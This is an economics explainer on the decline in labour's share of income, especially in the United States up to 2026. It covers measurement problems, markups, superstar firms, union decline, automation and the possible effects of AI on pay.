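The fall is widespread, but its size depends on the countries and years compared. According to the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2012*, the labour share fell in 26 of 30 advanced economies between 1990 and 2009, and the median fell from 66.1% to 61.7%. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2017 put the share in advanced economies almost four percentage points below its 1970 level. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the share fell in 42 of the 59 countries they studied, including the United States, Japan, China and Germany.

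The global labour share has changed less. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that workers received 52.4% of the world's income in 2024, down from 53.0% in 2014. Its 2024 estimates showed a fall of 1.6 percentage points since 2004, about 40% of which occurred during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2022.

These rates of decline are small compared with normal productivity growth. The OECD median labour share fell by about 0.4% of its value a year, and the global share by about 0.1% a year after 2014. The American share has fallen considerably faster since 2000.

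### How much of the fall is real?

The labour share is a ratio of two estimates, both hard to make. Economists have identified five measurement problems that could exaggerate the decline, two of which concern business owners' income.

The first problem is self-employment. Counting only employees' pay as labour income makes the labour share implausibly low in countries where most people are self-employed. In *Getting Income Shares Right* (2002), the economist Douglas Gollin showed that this method produces labour shares from about 5% to 80% across countries. After he adjusted for self-employment, most countries' shares were between 65% and 80%.

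The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their labour as employees. If a consultant earns $100 an hour and employees in the sector earn $50, the Bureau counts $50 as labour income and the other $50 as capital income. The measured labour share therefore falls when self-employed earnings grow faster than wages, even if all of those earnings come from work. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, estimates that about a third of the published American decline came from this procedure.

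The second problem is that some owners take their pay as profit. A dentist who has incorporated the practice can draw a salary or leave the money in the firm's profits, and American tax law often favours profits. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and two colleagues found that when such owners retire or die young, profits typically drop by about three quarters, so most of the profit was evidently pay for the owner's work. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022) estimates that this relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the American corporate labour share since the late 1970s.

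The third problem is how to count intellectual property. Statisticians once treated a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. American accounts have counted software as investment since 1999, and research since 2013. Suppose a firm adds $100 to national output and pays $60 in wages, $5 of which goes to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the new rules the software counts as output, so the total becomes $105. Wages are still $60, so the labour share falls from 60% to 57%. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng applied the old rules to the whole American series in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), and the long-run decline in the labour share disappeared.

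The new rules are arguably better, because software and patents produce income for their owners for years. That result therefore does not make the decline an error. But the change in rules does not affect wages. In the example, measured output per hour rises by 5%, the labour share falls by just under 5%, and the average wage stays the same.

Depreciation has a similar effect. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so a growing part of gross output goes to replacing old capital. In the American national accounts, depreciation rose from about 13% of gross domestic product in 1970 to about 16% in the early 2020s. That increase could lower labour's share of gross output from 60% to about 58% while its share of net output stayed at 69%, leaving owners of capital no better off relative to workers.

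The last problem is housing, which produces rent but employs hardly anyone. Statisticians also count as income the rent that homeowners in effect pay to themselves, so the labour share falls when housing becomes more expensive. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie found that housing accounted for all of the long-run increase in capital's share of net income in large developed economies since 1948. In other sectors, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered.

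Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton applied the point to comparisons between countries in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020). Outside the United States, official figures for the corporate sector often include a good deal of housing and self-employment. After they removed both, the labour share was fairly stable in every major economy except the United States, where it still fell.

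Housing can't explain the American record low, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied housing out of business output. The other corrections overlap and apply to different series and years, so they can't simply be added up. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), by Loukas Karabarbounis, still finds a continuing decline in the United States, in other countries and within many industries, and puts the American share in 2022 at its lowest since the Great Depression. The American fall seems real but smaller than the headline figure, and the worldwide fall seems more doubtful.

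### Why so many explanations fit

Economists have blamed the decline on automation, cheap capital, imports, ageing populations, market power and weaker unions. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed this research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) and noticed that the estimated effects of these causes add up to much more than the actual decline. Many studies attribute a large part of the decline to one cause, so they can't all be right if the causes are separate.

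Grossman and Oberfield argue that the causes are often not separate. Suppose a retailer automates its warehouses, undercuts small shops, takes over their customers and then charges more relative to its costs. From this same event, one economist will find that automation lowered the labour share, another that big firms gained market share, and a third that markups rose. Karabarbounis makes the related point that rising markups, concentration and globalisation have accompanied the falling labour share and may have some of the same causes.

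Comparisons between firms or regions can't settle the question either, because the national effect may be larger or smaller than the local one, as it may be with robots and wages.

### Four combinations of share and pay

The labour share and real pay can each rise or fall, and all four combinations have occurred. The American figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those for China, Italy and Britain are approximate and combine national accounts with official wage data.

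| Country and period | Labour share | Real average pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 to mid-2026 | down, from 56.5% to 52.8% | up 9% |
| China, 1995–2007 | down, from about 51% to 40% | more than tripled in towns |
| United States, 1990–2000 | up slightly | up about 15% |
| Italy, 2007–2013 | up one or two points | down a few per cent |
| Britain, 2009–2014 | down about two points | down about 6% |

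China is the most striking case of pay rising while labour's share fell. This happened partly because people left farming, where nearly all income counts as labour income. Suppose a worker produces $1,000 a year on a farm and keeps $900, then moves to a factory, where they produce $5,000 and earn $2,250. Labour's share of their output falls from 90% to 45%, but their pay rises by 150%.

The official Chinese figures also exaggerate the fall. Bai Chong-En and Qian Zhenjie (2010) found that more than half of the decline up to 2004 came from a change in method that reclassified self-employed people's income from labour to capital. Even if the true fall had been twice the official one, wages would still have risen, because output per worker grew so fast.

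Italy's labour share rose between 2007 and 2013 because pay fell by less than output. Output shrank by more than 8%, but employment fell much less, so output per worker dropped by about 6%. Labour shares often rise in recessions, when profits fall first, so a rising share can accompany a falling standard of living.

Britain had the worst combination for workers. Its labour share had jumped during the recession of 2008–09, so part of the later fall was a return to normal. The smaller share explains only a little of the lost pay. Consumer prices rose by about 16% in those five years, while the prices of what Britain produced rose by about 9%. This difference would have reduced real pay by about 6% if the labour share and output per hour had stayed constant. The main difference from the United States was that Britain's output per hour barely grew, so it did little to offset the losses.

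The labour share can hold steady or rise while firms adopt new technology, as it did in the United States in the 1990s. Output per hour grew quickly, especially in the second half of the decade, as firms bought computers and software. Real pay lagged behind output per hour only because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what firms produced.

These cases show that the direction of the labour share is a poor guide to the direction of pay. They were chosen to illustrate the combinations, so they can't establish how common each one is.

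### The American share since 2000

The American labour share stayed between about 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It peaked at 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%.

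Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares a labour share of 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 with 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The earlier figure comes from a 2017 publication, and later revisions may have changed it slightly. On these figures, the labour share fell by 17% of its 2000 level in just over 26 years, or about 0.7% a year.

That offset almost half of the growth in output per hour at the 2007–2019 rate of 1.5% a year, and about a third at the 2.1% rate since then. If the share had stayed at 63.9% and output per hour had still reached its 2026 level, average pay would have been 21% higher. But if the share fell mainly because of productive technology, output per hour might not have reached that level without it, so 21% is an upper estimate of the loss.

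The Bureau's figure is workers' share of nonfarm business output, and that output was about 76% of GDP in 2025. News reports often describe the figure as a share of GDP, as in the Reuters headline *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026). Nordqvist (2026) points out in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that the output that doesn't go to workers includes depreciation, interest, rent and taxes on production and imports, as well as profit. A higher import duty can therefore lower the labour share without making any company more profitable.

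The International Business Times reported that the broader measure, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, was on course in 2026 for its first full year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, who were a much larger part of the workforce in 1929. It therefore understates labour's share more in the early decades than it does now, and the true decline is larger than the series shows.

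### Pay in 2026

The labour share had already fallen to a record low of 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first reported. Real hourly pay was 1.3% higher that quarter than a year earlier, but it had apparently stopped growing by mid-2026. The next table uses the Bureau's September figures to show how much each part contributed. The last row is the product of the three above it.

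| | 2017 to second quarter of 2026 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | up 20.0% | up 2.2% |
| Labour share, proportional change | down 6.6% | down 3.4% |
| Output prices relative to consumer prices | down 2.6% | up 1.1% |
| Real hourly pay | up 9.2% | down 0.1% |

Over the longer period, output per hour grew enough to outweigh both the falling share and the rise in consumer prices, so real pay rose by 9%. With a constant share, it would have risen by 17%. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour rose by 2.2%, less than the 3.5% needed to make up for the smaller share. Workers avoided a larger loss because consumer prices rose more slowly than the prices businesses charged for their output.

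Hourly pay, before adjusting for inflation, rose by 3.7% over that year, which would have been a good raise in most recent years. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, described real pay as "flat to slight contraction" and blamed oil-driven inflation. Crosby reports that corporate profits, meanwhile, rose by 9% in a single quarter.

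The third-quarter figures look better. Real hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 1.1% and was 1.0% higher than a year earlier, while output per hour was up 2.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The labour share was 53.0%, which the report calls the lowest since 1947.

But 53.0% is higher than 52.8%, so it can be the lowest only if the Bureau had revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), a series that also includes farms, shows the share falling at an annual rate of 2.9% in the third quarter, which implies a second-quarter share of about 53.4%. It now shows a fall of 1.8% over the year to the second quarter, about half the fall in the September figures.

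The Bureau must have revised its pay figures too. On the September figures, the slow growth in the third quarter would have left real pay about 0.6% lower than a year earlier, rather than 1.0% higher. The apparent fall in pay in mid-2026 may therefore have been due to incomplete data.

The Employment Cost Index, from another survey, supports the gloomier view. It tracks the cost of a fixed mix of jobs, so it does not rise merely because low-paid workers leave. It rose by 3.4% in the year to September 2026, with wages up 3.1% and benefits up 3.9%, according to Newsroom America's *US Compensation Costs Rise 0.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). The Bureau's productivity figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over roughly the same period, which would leave real pay almost unchanged.

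Revisions of this size are normal. The published figure for early 2026 also varies, from 53.7% in Crosby's account to 54.1% in CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*. The long decline is many times larger than these differences, but they can affect whether pay rose or fell in a particular year.

### Did the fall begin before AI?

About two thirds of the fall in the labour share between 2000 and mid-2026 had happened by 2017, when the Bureau's indexes imply an average share of about 56.5%. That was five years before ChatGPT appeared. Computers and industrial robots may have contributed to this part of the fall, but generative AI can't have.

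The more recent fall is harder to explain. Scheid (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, attributes it at least partly to the adoption of AI. Daco disagrees, attributing the productivity gains behind the fall to about a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and firms hiring less after overhiring in the pandemic. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies.

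Returns on capital offer some support for an earlier cause. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return in the nonfinancial corporate sector rose around the time of the pandemic and was still at that higher level in early 2026. Generative AI was not yet widely used when the rise began.

The share's fall in the latest year also does not look like the result of a wave of very productive automation. Output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as its average since 1947. The share fell because businesses' prices rose faster than their labour costs. Expensive oil probably explains part of that, since it raises the value of what American oil producers sell without requiring more work.

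AI may still have had an effect. So-so automation, which lowers the labour share while adding little to output, would be hard to see in the productivity figures. AI could also have raised profits at the companies that sell chips and computing power, regardless of its effect on their customers.

Much of the equipment is very new. Roytburg reports that net American imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, ran at about $50 billion a year until 2023 and reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. The server adds to output, and may displace workers, only once firms use it.

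Daco compares this with the 1990s, when a few companies made the early investments and took the early profits. Cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages followed. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, and thinks the labour share could fall below 50% if a few firms continue to collect most of the gains.

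## When the share falls because of market power or weaker bargaining

A few firms can keep most of the gains from a new technology only if rivals can't undercut them. Those firms can charge more relative to their costs, which lowers the labour share even if no machine takes over a task. The share also falls when employers gain power over pay or unions lose it. None of these changes raises output by itself, so there is no extra output to offset the effect of the smaller share on pay.

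### What a higher markup does to pay

A markup is the ratio of a firm's price to its cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a baker earns $20 an hour and bakes ten loaves an hour, so each loaf costs $2 to make, ignoring flour and ovens. If the markup rises from 1.10 to 1.25, the price of a loaf rises from $2.20 to $2.50, and an hour's pay buys 8 loaves instead of 9.1. If other prices rise by the same proportion, the baker's real wage falls by 12%, even though hourly pay and output haven't changed.

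With a markup μ, the real wage is the marginal product of labour divided by μ. If μ rises from 1.10 to 1.25 and the marginal product doesn't change, the real wage falls by 12%. The labour share also falls by 12% of its value, for example from 60% to about 53%. Output per hour would have to grow by 14% to keep pay level.

The lost wages become pure profit, which is what a firm has left after paying its workers and the full cost of its capital, including a normal return to investors. Under constant returns to scale, pure profit is 9% of output at a markup of 1.10 and 20% at 1.25.

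A higher markup also makes another machine less profitable, because the firm would have to cut its prices to sell the extra output. Firms therefore invest less, and workers lose more. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital has a weight of 0.4, output per hour eventually falls by about 8% and the wage by 19%. After automation, investment can instead turn an initial wage loss into a gain.

### Employers' power and unions

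Employers have power over pay when workers can't easily go elsewhere. Suppose a hospital employs 100 nurses at $40 an hour and has to offer $40.10 to attract one more. It must give the other 100 the same raise, so the new nurse costs it $50.10 an hour. The hospital hires only if the nurse adds at least that much, which leaves pay at 80% of the marginal product. If a raise of 4 cents had been enough, pay would have been 91%. If a merger of local hospitals lowered pay from 91% to 80% of the same marginal product, nurses would earn 12% less, the same cut as the rise in the markup caused. The hospital would also employ fewer nurses.

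Unions can win workers part of a firm's pure profit. If a car maker earns $12 of pure profit per hour of work and the union secures a quarter of it, a worker whose market wage is $27 gets $30. Without the union, pay drops by 10% and profits rise by $3 an hour, and prices and output need not change.

The economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers think that this kind of loss explains most of what has happened in the United States. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, and about 6% do now. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), they estimate that the extra pay workers got from unions, large firms and high-paying industries fell from about 12% of net corporate output in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s.

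Brookings' *Declining worker power and American economic performance* summarises the case against the main alternative explanation, rising monopoly power. More monopoly power should have raised prices and reduced employment, but average inflation and unemployment both fell. The point about inflation is rather weak, because raising markups from 1.10 to 1.25 over 30 years adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to inflation, which a central bank could easily offset.

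Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, object that labour shares also fell in countries where unions fared quite differently. This objection is weaker if, as Gutiérrez and Piton found, most of the decline outside the United States disappears when housing and self-employment are excluded.

### Have pure profits grown?

Pure profits don't appear in company accounts, because most firms own their capital and so don't report what it costs to use it for a year. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) estimates that cost for American corporations outside finance from 1984 to 2014. The cost is the return that lenders and shareholders require, plus depreciation, minus any expected rise in the capital's price, adjusted for tax. An office worth $880,000 might cost 5% of its value a year, or $44,000. Laptops worth $70,000 lose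 value much faster, so they might cost 41%, or $28,700.

As interest rates fell, the yearly cost of capital dropped from 18.9% of the capital's value to 13.3%. Firms did not add enough capital to make up for this, so capital costs fell from 32% of output to 25%. The labour share also fell, by 11% of its initial level. Pure profits rose from −5.6% of output to 7.9%, an increase worth $14,600 per employee in 2014. Roughly half of that increase corresponds to the fall in the labour share and half to the fall in capital costs as a share of output.

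For every dollar of labour costs, firms spent 49 cents on capital in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. This fall is evidence against the view that firms simply replaced workers with machines.

But nobody can observe the return that shareholders require. Barkai sets it five percentage points above the yield on government bonds throughout, so if shareholders now demand a larger premium, some of the measured profit is a cost of capital. The starting year also matters, because interest rates were very high in 1984 and a negative pure profit suggests that the method overstates capital costs for that time. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), applied similar accounting to earlier decades and found that profits were even higher in the 1960s and 1970s, when labour's share was also high.

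Firms also own capital that statisticians miss, such as brands and know-how. But this missing capital would have to be worth much more than all the capital in the official figures to explain most of the rise in profits. Pure profits have therefore probably grown since the 1980s, though perhaps by much less than 13.5 points.

### The dispute over markups

The best-known estimate of markups comes from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which uses the accounts of American listed companies from 1955 to 2016. If a firm minimises its costs, its markup equals its sales divided by its spending on a variable input, multiplied by the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input. The paper uses "cost of goods sold" as the variable input, which covers materials and production workers. The average markup rose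 from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while the median did not change.

A markup rise that large would by itself cut the real wage by 25%, more than the entire fall in the labour share. However, part of the markup pays for overheads such as marketing and head offices, including many people's salaries. These overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. Profit after all costs rose from about 1% of sales to 8%, so the share of sales going to everyone else, including workers and suppliers, fell by about 7%, from 99% to 92%.

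A comment by Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the code behind the estimate had dropped 27% of the observations, which the article did not mention. Most were dropped because firms did not report overheads separately, though that figure isn't needed to calculate a markup. With those observations restored, almost all of the increase in markups came from finance and insurance, where the method is unreliable because it counts interest received as sales but usually ignores interest paid. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae reached 2,130% in 2016.

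Without finance, the average markup rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35, which would lower wages by less than 4%. De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug companies caused the difference. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got much the same result, so their criticism seems sound.

Both sides agree that sales have shifted towards firms with high markups. In the corrected data, this shift accounts for the entire increase in markups, and markups within existing firms fell on average. This is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, by De Loecker and Eeckhout, also attributes the increase largely to this shift.

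### Superstar firms

Autor and colleagues call the firms that gained these sales "superstars". They are unusually productive, with high markups and low labour shares. As customers move to them, the national labour share falls, even if each firm's own share stays constant.

Census data on American firms in six sectors from 1982 to 2012 support this account. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and the labour share fell most where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a rise of ten percentage points in the four largest firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. Most of the national decline came from this shift in sales between firms.

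Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, find that labour's share of manufacturing output fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the share at the typical factory rose by over three percentage points. The overall decline came from factories whose labour shares fell as they grew, rather than from factories whose shares were low from the start.

The rise of a superstar firm can be good or bad for pay. Suppose workers at a new bakery earn $20 an hour, the same as workers at the old bakeries, but bake 15 loaves an hour instead of ten. The new bakery has to charge less than $2.20 a loaf while the old ones can still sell at that price. Once they close, it may be able to raise its price.

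| Bread market | Loaves per hour of work | Price | Labour share | Loaves an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bakeries | 10 | $2.20 | 91% | 9.1 |
| Superstar with rivals | 15 | $2.10 | 63% | 9.5 |
| Superstar without rivals | 15 | $2.50 | 53% | 8.0 |
| Protected bakery, no better than the old ones | 10 | $2.50 | 80% | 8.0 |

Pay is higher at the superstar firm that faces competition than at the bakery protected from it, even though the labour share is lower. Concentration and the labour share therefore can't show whether workers are worse off. That depends on whether the firm became more productive and whether rivals still limit its prices.

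The evidence on productivity is fairly encouraging, since Autor and colleagues found that productivity and innovation grew faster in industries that became more concentrated. They doubt that weak American enforcement was the main cause of the concentration, because it followed a similar path in Europe, where competition authorities have been stricter with large firms. But a firm that wins its market through efficiency can still defend it by other means. In a companion model, De Loecker and colleagues attribute the rise in market power to both technology and changes in market structure, and find that the net effect on welfare is negative.

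### Automation that removes well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's policy of paying well to keep staff motivated. Economists call this extra pay a rent. It doesn't include higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work.

Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the welding for $25 an hour. The firm saves $2 an hour by installing it, and the welder loses $7. The economy loses $5, because it spends $25 on a machine to free a worker who adds only $20 in the next job. If the machine cost $15, the firm would save $12, and the economy would gain $5.

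Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms seek to automate jobs that pay above the competitive wage, since replacing a $27 worker saves more than replacing a $20 worker who does the same task. Automation can then lower the average wage permanently, even if investors can build machines at a constant cost. Caselli and Manning's result that workers gain in the long run doesn't apply here, because it assumes competitive wages.

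To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied detailed demographic groups in the United States from 1980 to 2016. In the groups most exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th wage percentiles, where jobs that pay rents would tend to be. Exposed workers also moved out of industries and occupations that paid unusually well for their kind of worker, or that people seldom quit. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternative jobs.

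With a premium of 35%, a machine has to cut the cost of a task by more than 26% for average pay to rise. At a saving of 30%, the lost premiums would cancel most of the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that lost premiums offset 60–90% of this. They estimate that consumption rose by only 0.45–1.95%, and in their model average pay rises by the same percentage.

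The estimate assumes that pay premiums are rigid. If the welder could keep the job by accepting $24 an hour, the firm would not buy the machine. Workers did move out of high-premium jobs, which suggests that pay did not adjust enough to save those jobs. Some of the measured premium may still reflect skills missing from the data.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data:

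| Cause | Pure profits | Investment | Prices of the product | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation under competition | little lasting change | up | down | depends on the saving |
| Protected market power | up | down | up | buys less everywhere |
| Efficient superstars | up | up or steady | down while rivals remain | similar to other firms |
| Weaker unions | up | steady or up | steady or down | premiums shrink within firms |
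| Automation of jobs with rents | little lasting change | up | down slightly | fewer jobs pay a premium |

Prices are a useful check because they don't depend on the cost of capital. In *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?*, Conlon, Miller and colleagues use the rule that the percentage change in price is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in the markup and marginal cost. If markups rise and prices don't, marginal cost must have fallen.

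The American record before AI doesn't fit any single row. High profits and weak investment point to protected market power, while productivity growth in industries that became more concentrated points to efficient superstar firms. Shrinking pay premiums fit both weaker unions and the automation of well-paid jobs. These causes can also reinforce one another. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that an employer with power over pay has an extra reason to automate, because hiring one more person means raising everyone's wage.

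### What the tests suggest about AI firms

The surge in American imports of large computers shows that investment in AI is strong, unlike the weak investment of 1984–2014. That counts against protected market power as the main explanation so far, although firms may also be spending heavily to win a dominant position.

Profits are very uneven. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported sales of $27 billion in the year to January 2023 and $130 billion two years later. Over the same period, its sales rose from 2.3 to 4 times the direct cost of its products. After research and other overheads, its operating profit was 62% of sales in the later year. OpenAI, by contrast, was still losing money in 2025.

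The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a model about as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Together with Nvidia's profits, these falling prices resemble the case of an efficient superstar firm whose customers compete with one another and so pass the savings on. But competition among sellers of older models is weak evidence about how much pricing power sellers of the newest ones have.

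In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, base pay has hardly responded to AI, so there is little sign that AI has weakened the bargaining position of people who already have jobs. But it could still be removing jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, and a graduate who can't get a well-paid programming job and takes a lower-paid one loses that premium even if no employer cuts anyone's pay.

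Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) says in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that AI could become a commodity that small firms can afford, or a few companies could dominate the market. Large developers have an advantage in data and computing power, and they can use their AI to help develop the next model, which could make their lead unusually hard to close. Barr doesn't predict which will happen.

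Suppose, in the task model, that AI can do 1% of all tasks at a tenth of what workers cost. If competition forces sellers to charge no more than this cost, the average wage eventually rises by 4.0%. A monopolist could charge 90% of what workers cost and still find buyers, and the wage would rise by only 0.2%. The labour share falls from 60% to 59% in both cases.

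## Average pay and the pay of most workers

Even if cheap AI raises the average wage by 4%, most workers may get none of the increase. Suppose ten people work at a firm, nine of them for $20 an hour and one for $60. Their average wage is $24, and the firm produces $40 per hour of work, so the labour share is 60%. The firm then automates part of the nine workers' jobs. Output rises to $50 per hour of work, the nine now earn $18, and the tenth, who runs the new system, earns $100. The average wage has risen by 9%, to $26.20, although nine of the ten workers earn 10% less. The labour share has fallen to 52%.

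The median wage, that of the worker in the middle, has dropped from $20 to $18. To track it, the wage identity needs two more terms, one for prices and one for the gap between median and average pay:

median real pay = output per hour × labour share × (output prices ÷ consumer prices) × (median pay ÷ average pay).

The typical worker can therefore fall behind productivity even if the labour share never changes.

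### From output per hour to the median wage

Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to American unions, estimated each term in *The Wedges between Productivity and Median Compensation Growth* (2012). He also separated wages from benefits such as health insurance, because wages grow more slowly than total compensation when benefits become more expensive.

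| United States, 1973–2011 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| **Growth of output per hour** | **1.56** |
| Consumer prices rose faster than output prices | −0.44 |
| The labour share fell | −0.25 |
| **Growth of average compensation** | **0.87** |
| Average pay pulled away from median pay | −0.60 |
| **Growth of median compensation** | **0.27** |
| Benefits grew faster than wages | −0.17 |
| **Growth of the median wage** | **0.10** |

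Over the 38 years, output per hour rose by 80%, average compensation by 39%, median compensation by 11% and the median wage by 4%. Growing inequality among workers was the largest cause of the gap between output per hour and the median wage. The falling labour share explains only about a sixth of that gap. It mattered more later in the period, accounting for about 45% of the gap between output per hour and median compensation between 2000 and 2011.

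The figures for the median are less certain than the others. Mishel had no direct data on the median worker's benefits, so he assumed that the ratio of benefits to wages was the same for that worker as for workers in general. The figures also depend on the choice of price index. If the index overstated inflation by a tenth of a percentage point a year, median compensation would have risen by about 15% instead of 11%.

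### Does pay still follow productivity?

Economists who disagree about whether pay has kept up with productivity are often measuring different things. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), Martin Feldstein used average compensation, including benefits, and adjusted it for the prices of what businesses produce. This measure grew 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2006, almost as fast as output per hour, which grew 1.9%. Comparing the two is the right way to judge whether workers received a steady share of what they produced.

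In *Decoupling of Wage Growth and Productivity Growth?* (2013), João Paulo Pessoa and John Van Reenen call a gap on Feldstein's measure "net decoupling". They use "gross decoupling" for the gap between output per hour and the median wage, which excludes benefits and is adjusted for consumer prices. Over about 40 years, they found substantial gross decoupling in the United States and less in Britain, where there was almost no net decoupling. They expected little net decoupling in general, because it requires a falling labour share and such falls had rarely lasted long. The American share has since fallen to a record low, so their expectation now looks too optimistic.

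Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel focus more on what typical workers can buy. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), they found that output per hour, after depreciation, rose by 72% between 1973 and 2014, while median compensation rose by 9%. They attribute over two thirds of the gap to inequality, counting both the falling labour share and the growing difference between average and median pay.

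These findings are compatible, but economists disagree about whether faster productivity growth would still raise typical pay. Stansbury and Summers tested this in *Productivity and Pay* (2018) by checking whether American pay grew faster in periods when productivity did. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median compensation. They conclude that productivity was still pushing typical pay up while something else held it down. They estimate that median compensation would have been about 41% higher by 2016 if productivity had grown as fast after 1973 as in the previous quarter-century, and about a third higher if the ratio of median to average pay had returned to its 1973 level.

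Stansbury and Summers also doubt that technology caused the divergence. They reason that if it had, pay should have fallen behind faster when productivity grew quickly, and they found little sign of that. Bivens and Mishel, who blame policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, would agree. But the test works best for technology that raises productivity a lot. So-so automation raises it only a little, so it could hold down typical pay for decades without producing a period of fast productivity growth.

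Pay inequality has since narrowed somewhat. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that competition for workers after the pandemic raised low wages quickly, reversing about a third of the growth since 1980 in the pay gap between high and low earners. Family incomes also became slightly more equal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that real median family income rose by 7% between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while the mean fell by 6%. However, each survey covers the previous year's income, including profits from selling shares and property. Those profits were unusually large in 2021, which probably explains much of the fall in the mean, so the figures are weak evidence about wages.

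The labour share now accounts for more of the gap between output per hour and average real pay than it used to. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2017 to mid-2026, it accounts for about 70% of the gap, and prices account for the rest. A falling labour share probably matters more to a typical worker now than it did in the late twentieth century.

### Which workers lost tasks to machines

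Automation may be partly responsible for the growing gap between average and median pay. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* and its supplement, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much of the work done by each group had been taken over by machines, and compared this with the change in the group's pay between 1980 and 2016.

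Nobody records directly which tasks a group has lost, so they inferred it from the labour share of each industry. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers:

- the fraction of the group's pay that came from that industry;
- how concentrated the group was in routine jobs there, relative to the industry's average worker;
- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share.

The sum over all industries is the group's task displacement. Suppose a group of men earns 40% of its pay in car-making, where the labour share has fallen by 30%, and the rest in hotels, where it has not changed. The men are 1.5 times as concentrated in routine car-making jobs as the average worker in that industry, so their task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 30%, or 18%. A group of engineers who also earn 40% of their pay in car-making, but are only half as concentrated in its routine jobs as the average worker there,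 has a task displacement of 6%.

Groups with 10 percentage points more task displacement had about 16% less wage growth over the period. The men in the example would therefore have lost about 19% relative to the engineers. Differences in task displacement account for 50% to 70% of the differences in wage growth between groups of American workers.

An industry's labour share can also fall because markups rise or unions weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the exercise using only the part of each fall that robots, specialised machinery and software could explain. The relation held, both in this test and when they controlled for market power, falling union membership and other kinds of investment. This makes automation a likely cause of the relative losses, but comparing groups can't show whether any group's pay fell in absolute terms.

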